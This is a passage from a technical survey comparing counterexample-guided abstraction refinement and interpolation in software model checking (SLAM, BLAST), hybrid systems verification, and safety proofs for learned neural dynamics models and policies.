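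This predicate completes the proof. If i = j, then x = y at the start and each loop iteration preserves this equality, so y is 0 when x is 0. Rümmer calls a condition an inductive invariant if it holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it rules out the error.

### How refinement produces endless predicates

Another interpolant for the same path, "x₂ = i − 1 and y₂ = j − 1", also removes it, but the next counterexample goes round the loop twice and leads to x = i − 2, the one after that to x = i − 3, and so on. Weakest preconditions fail in a similar way. Jhala and McMillan show that working backwards from the assertion gives x = 0, x = 1, x = 2, and so on without end.

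Both failures have counterparts in the one-dimensional network from the first section, where refinement never ends if it always cuts at the edge of the reachable states or always at the edge of the bad states. For the path A, B, C, the condition "x ≤ c" is an interpolant for every c from 1.4 to 2.733, but it is an inductive invariant only for c from 1.8 to 2.2. For example, "x ≤ 2.5" holds throughout every run from A, but it is not an inductive invariant because the network maps 2.5 to 2.65.

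Jhala and McMillan's remedy is to limit which predicates the tool may use. At first, a predicate that compares two variables may only use a difference of 0, so the tool cannot express x = i − 1 and has to find x = y. If a spurious path has no interpolant within the limit, the tool raises the limit by 1. Each limit allows finitely many predicates, so the tool cannot keep adding predicates forever without raising the limit. Once the limit allows a set that proves the program safe, the tool never has to raise it again, so the procedure ends whenever such a set exists. This is consistent with the undecidability results, because some safe systems have no such set.

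They tested the idea on 13 small C programs they had written themselves. All of the programs have loops whose counters must appear in the invariant. SatAbs and Magic, two tools based on weakest preconditions, verified none of them. BLAST, which uses interpolation, verified 8 without the limit and 12 with it, each in under 30 seconds. The remaining program needed the condition i ≤ j ≤ 200, which the tool could not express until the limit reached 200.

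A similar rule would help with the network. Among the cuts that remove the path, it would give the one with the fewest digits. The only whole number between 1.4 and 2.733 is 2, and a cut there completes the proof. If the network's constant is 1 instead of 0.9, the range is 1.5 to 2.667, and the rule again gives 2, which the midway rule never produces.

The example is unusually easy for the rule, because its second unit switches at exactly 2 and trained weights are rarely round numbers. If a network of this kind is robustly safe, a range of cuts still works, and the wider the range, the fewer digits a cut needs. With more dimensions, the rule also has to limit the direction of the cut. Jhala and McMillan's prover handles only simple arithmetic conditions such as x − y ≤ c, and they say it is unclear what limit would suit richer arithmetic, which a network's weighted sums require.

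### The record on real programs

SLAM, a tool from Microsoft, checks whether device drivers follow the rules of the Windows operating system. One rule is that a driver must acquire and release a lock alternately. In an example from *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011), a driver acquires the lock if x > 0 and later releases it if x > 0. SLAM takes its first predicates from the rule, so at first it tracks only whether the driver holds the lock. The checker then finds a path on which the driver releases the lock without acquiring it. This path is impossible because x > 0 would have to be false and then true, and x never changes. SLAM adds the predicate x > 0, and the next check proves that the driver follows the rule.

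In one test, Microsoft used the tool to check 100 drivers, the largest with about 30,000 lines, against 80 rules. The 8,000 runs took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, and over 97 per cent ended with a proof or a reported bug within the 20-minute limit. During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran the tool after all its other tests and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers.

The first version was much less reliable. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010), in *SLAM2*, compared it with its successor on 5,727 checks. For an older class of drivers, the rate of false alarms, including runs without a useful answer, fell from 25.7 per cent to under 4 per cent. Two of the problems they addressed also occur with networks:

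- The first version approximated each statement separately and lost information between statements, much as interval arithmetic does when it bounds a network one operation at a time. SLAM2 approximates a sequence of statements together.
- Refinement could stall, because an imprecise abstraction allowed the same path again even after the tool had added the right predicates. A loop over cells can stall in this way if its enclosures are too loose. SLAM's remedy is to make the transitions more precise without adding predicates, which corresponds to tightening an enclosure.

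Ball and colleagues also discovered that the first version had sometimes left out possible transitions, so that it could "verify" a faulty program.

BLAST showed that interpolation could extend refinement to larger programs. *Abstractions from proofs* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2004) applied it to C programs with more than 130,000 lines, which methods with less compact abstractions could not handle. Local predicates help keep the abstraction compact. Rümmer explains that a tool can maintain a separate set of predicates for each position in the program, so a new predicate does not have to split cells everywhere. A learned dynamics model applies the same update at every step and has no such positions. The closest equivalent is to use a predicate only in one region of the state space, as the refinement loop does when it splits a single cell.

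The leading software verifiers now draw on several techniques, including counterexample-guided refinement, interpolation, automata and bounded model checking. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) describes the 2026 software verification competition as the largest comparison ever made in the field. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) reports that UAutomizer came first overall on C programs and CPAchecker second. CPAchecker won the category for reaching error states, according to the SV-COMP (2026) results.

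Even so, Bentele, Podelski and colleagues (2025) note in *Temporal HAL-API Dependencies as a Gateway to Formal Embedded Software Development* that software model checking is not yet part of mainstream development, though they count device drivers among its successes. One obstacle is that someone has to write the rules. Microsoft had more than 470 by 2011 and could reuse them across thousands of drivers, but developers of embedded software have to write new ones for each hardware interface. A property such as "this robot must not hit that wall" is also specific to one system, though it is usually much shorter.

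### Refinement for hybrid systems

A room with a heater is a simple hybrid system. It has two modes, on and off, and in each mode a differential equation describes the temperature. A cell consists of a mode and a set of temperatures. Checking even one step of a counterexample can therefore require solving a differential equation for a whole set of starting temperatures.

Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues (2003), in *Verification of Hybrid Systems Based on Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, compute reachable sets with several methods, some of which take much more computation than others. A tool can try a quick enclosure first and compute a tighter one only if the first is inconclusive. Tests of their prototype indicated advantages over existing methods.

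The heated room shows why this helps. Suppose a timer keeps the heater off for two hours, the temperature T starts between 20 and 22 degrees, and it changes at the rate −0.2(T − 10) degrees per hour. In an abstract counterexample, the room cools below 16 degrees in this time. The quick check uses only the fastest possible cooling rate. Since T never exceeds 22, the room loses at most 2.4 degrees per hour, so T stays above 15.2, which is not enough to rule out the counterexample. Solving the equation gives a minimum of 10 + 10e^(−0.4), or about 16.7 degrees, which rules it out. The checks for networks follow the same sequence, from intervals to linear bounds to an exact encoding.

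Alur, Dang and Ivančić defined cells with predicates on the continuous variables, as software tools do with program variables. Fehnker and colleagues (2005) refined the abstraction using fragments of counterexamples. If no run can pass through three particular cells in a row, every path containing that sequence is spurious, so one check can rule out many counterexamples. But this works only if the fragment is impossible from every state in its first cell, including states that no run reaches. Checking fragments would not have helped in the worked example, where the path A, B, C is spurious but the fragments A to B and B to C are both feasible.

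Hybrid systems, like networks, have real-valued states, and the refinement loop may not end. Krogh's 2017 catalogue entry describes *CheckMate*, a refinement tool for nonlinear hybrid systems, as "Not guaranteed to terminate". Much current work computes reachable sets directly. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers two tools, CORA and JuliaReach, on eight benchmark problems for systems with linear continuous dynamics. Both mainly compute reachable sets. CORA also entered the 2026 competition for neural networks, and Ladner and colleagues report that it and five other tools solved all 72 problems of one benchmark. Set computations thus carry over quite easily between hybrid systems and neural networks.

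### A comparison step by step

| | Software | Hybrid systems | Learned dynamics models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cells | Conditions in the rule or program | Modes, switching conditions, and the initial and unsafe sets | A grid, or only the initial and unsafe sets |
| One step of a path | A few assignments and a condition | Motion under a differential equation | One application of the network |
| Feasibility check | An SMT query about the path formula | Enclosures of the reachable set | Enclosures, or a query with two cases for each undecided ReLU |
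| What the concrete model represents | The program and its surroundings | A physical process | The process that produced the data |

The feasibility check is usually easier for software because the path determines which way the program goes at every condition, leaving only one combination of branches to check. A path through cells leaves open which ReLUs are active, so the solver may have to try many combinations. Cutting the state space at every switching boundary would avoid this, but it can create up to 2^N cells for a network with N ReLUs, which moves the exponential growth from the check to the abstraction.

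The complete loops closest to SLAM's are those for known dynamics with a neural policy. The slowest safety proof in the 2023 study by Vinzent and colleagues took 11.7 hours for a policy with 128 hidden neurons, whereas SLAM took seconds on average for a whole driver. These figures do not give a meaningful ratio, because the computers and properties were different and lines of code cannot be converted into neurons. They still show a difference in maturity, since SLAM was a routine check before the release of a commercial product, while the largest neural policies in the study were small by the standards of the time.

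The five-dimensional model of Adams and colleagues is the largest example in the earlier sections in which a network represents the whole dynamics and the bounds are sound. However, their refinement does not use counterexamples, so the example is not evidence about the complete counterexample-guided loop.

In all three fields, an explanation of why one counterexample is spurious can also cover others. In software, the predicate x = y covers any number of loop iterations because each iteration changes both variables by the same amount. In hybrid systems, a spurious fragment covers every path that contains it. For a learned model, a cut through the network's state space covers longer paths if no state on the safe side moves across it, which depends on where the network's runs settle. Programmers often write loops that preserve a simple relation between variables. Training a network to predict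 the next state does not reward such relations, although a network that has learned a conserved quantity, such as energy, may approximately preserve it.

Software also has a gap between the model and the world, though a smaller one. Windows calls a driver's functions and the driver calls Windows functions, so Microsoft had to write simplified versions of the surrounding code to check the driver. Ball and colleagues note that mistakes in these versions, or in the rules, can cause false alarms. For the older class of drivers, 10 per cent of the defects the improved tool reported were not real. Hybrid systems are closer to learned dynamics models in this respect, since equations for a physical process can also be wrong. With a neural policy, the network is the deployed component and only the equations around it are a model.

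### Are useful predicates easier to find in a program than in a network?

One possible explanation for SLAM's success is that a program's text contains the right predicates, whereas a network's weights are just numbers. The lock example fits this explanation, because "x > 0" appears in the code. The policy experiments also give it some support, because in most of the rounds behind the 14 proofs, the tool took its predicates from the known rules of the environment. If a network had replaced those rules, the tool would have had no such predicates to start from.

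But the program text does not always contain the predicates a proof needs. The predicate x = y appears nowhere in Jhala and McMillan's program, and the two tools that worked backwards from conditions in the text verified none of the 13 test programs. SLAM did well partly because most driver rules depend on the order of function calls and on few facts about the data. It could not prove properties that depend on complicated data structures in memory.

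The weights do contain some predicates. The switching boundary of each first-layer ReLU can be read from the network, and in both the one-dimensional and the two-dimensional example, a cut at one of these boundaries proves safety. But both networks were built by hand and have only two units. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each, and their boundaries in deeper layers bend wherever an earlier unit switches.

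A large program also contains far more conditions than a proof needs, so SLAM2 takes predicates only from an unsatisfiable core, a small part of the path formula that the solver finds to be contradictory on its own. The same could work for a network. If a solver refutes a path by splitting on certain ReLUs, the boundaries of those units are reasonable candidates for the next cut. But cuts at switching boundaries cannot help where the network is already linear.

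A policy's decision boundaries are another source of predicates. In the 2023 study of variable selection, some variants placed cuts at an estimate of the boundary, but the overall results were inconclusive. The tree policies that Jain and colleagues tested are more informative, because their boundaries resemble the conditions in a program. They were much faster to verify than neural policies, which suggests that readable boundaries matter a good deal, but trees also make each solver query easier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the boundaries.

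Interpolation does not require program text. Rümmer describes interpolation procedures for linear arithmetic over the real numbers, and that arithmetic can express a path through a ReLU network, with two cases for each unit. Any spurious path through cells with flat boundaries therefore has an interpolant, and a tool may not need a special procedure to find it. If an enclosure contains every reachable state of the failure cell and none of the bad ones, membership in that enclosure is an interpolant, and so is a midway cut that separates the two groups. It is harder to find an interpolant that is simple and also covers longer paths. An interpolant derived from a solver's proof can be very large if the proof needed many cases.

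Rümmer also explains how to use interpolants without cells. The algorithm starts with the set of initial states and finds an interpolant that contains everything reachable in one step but excludes states a few steps from an error. It adds the interpolant's states to the set and repeats until the set stops growing. In the one-dimensional example, the first interpolant could be "x ≤ 2". The network maps every such state to at most 1.9, so the set has stopped growing and the proof is complete. Systems with infinitely many states typically don't meet the conditions that guarantee an answer, but Rümmer says the algorithm tends to work well on them in practice.
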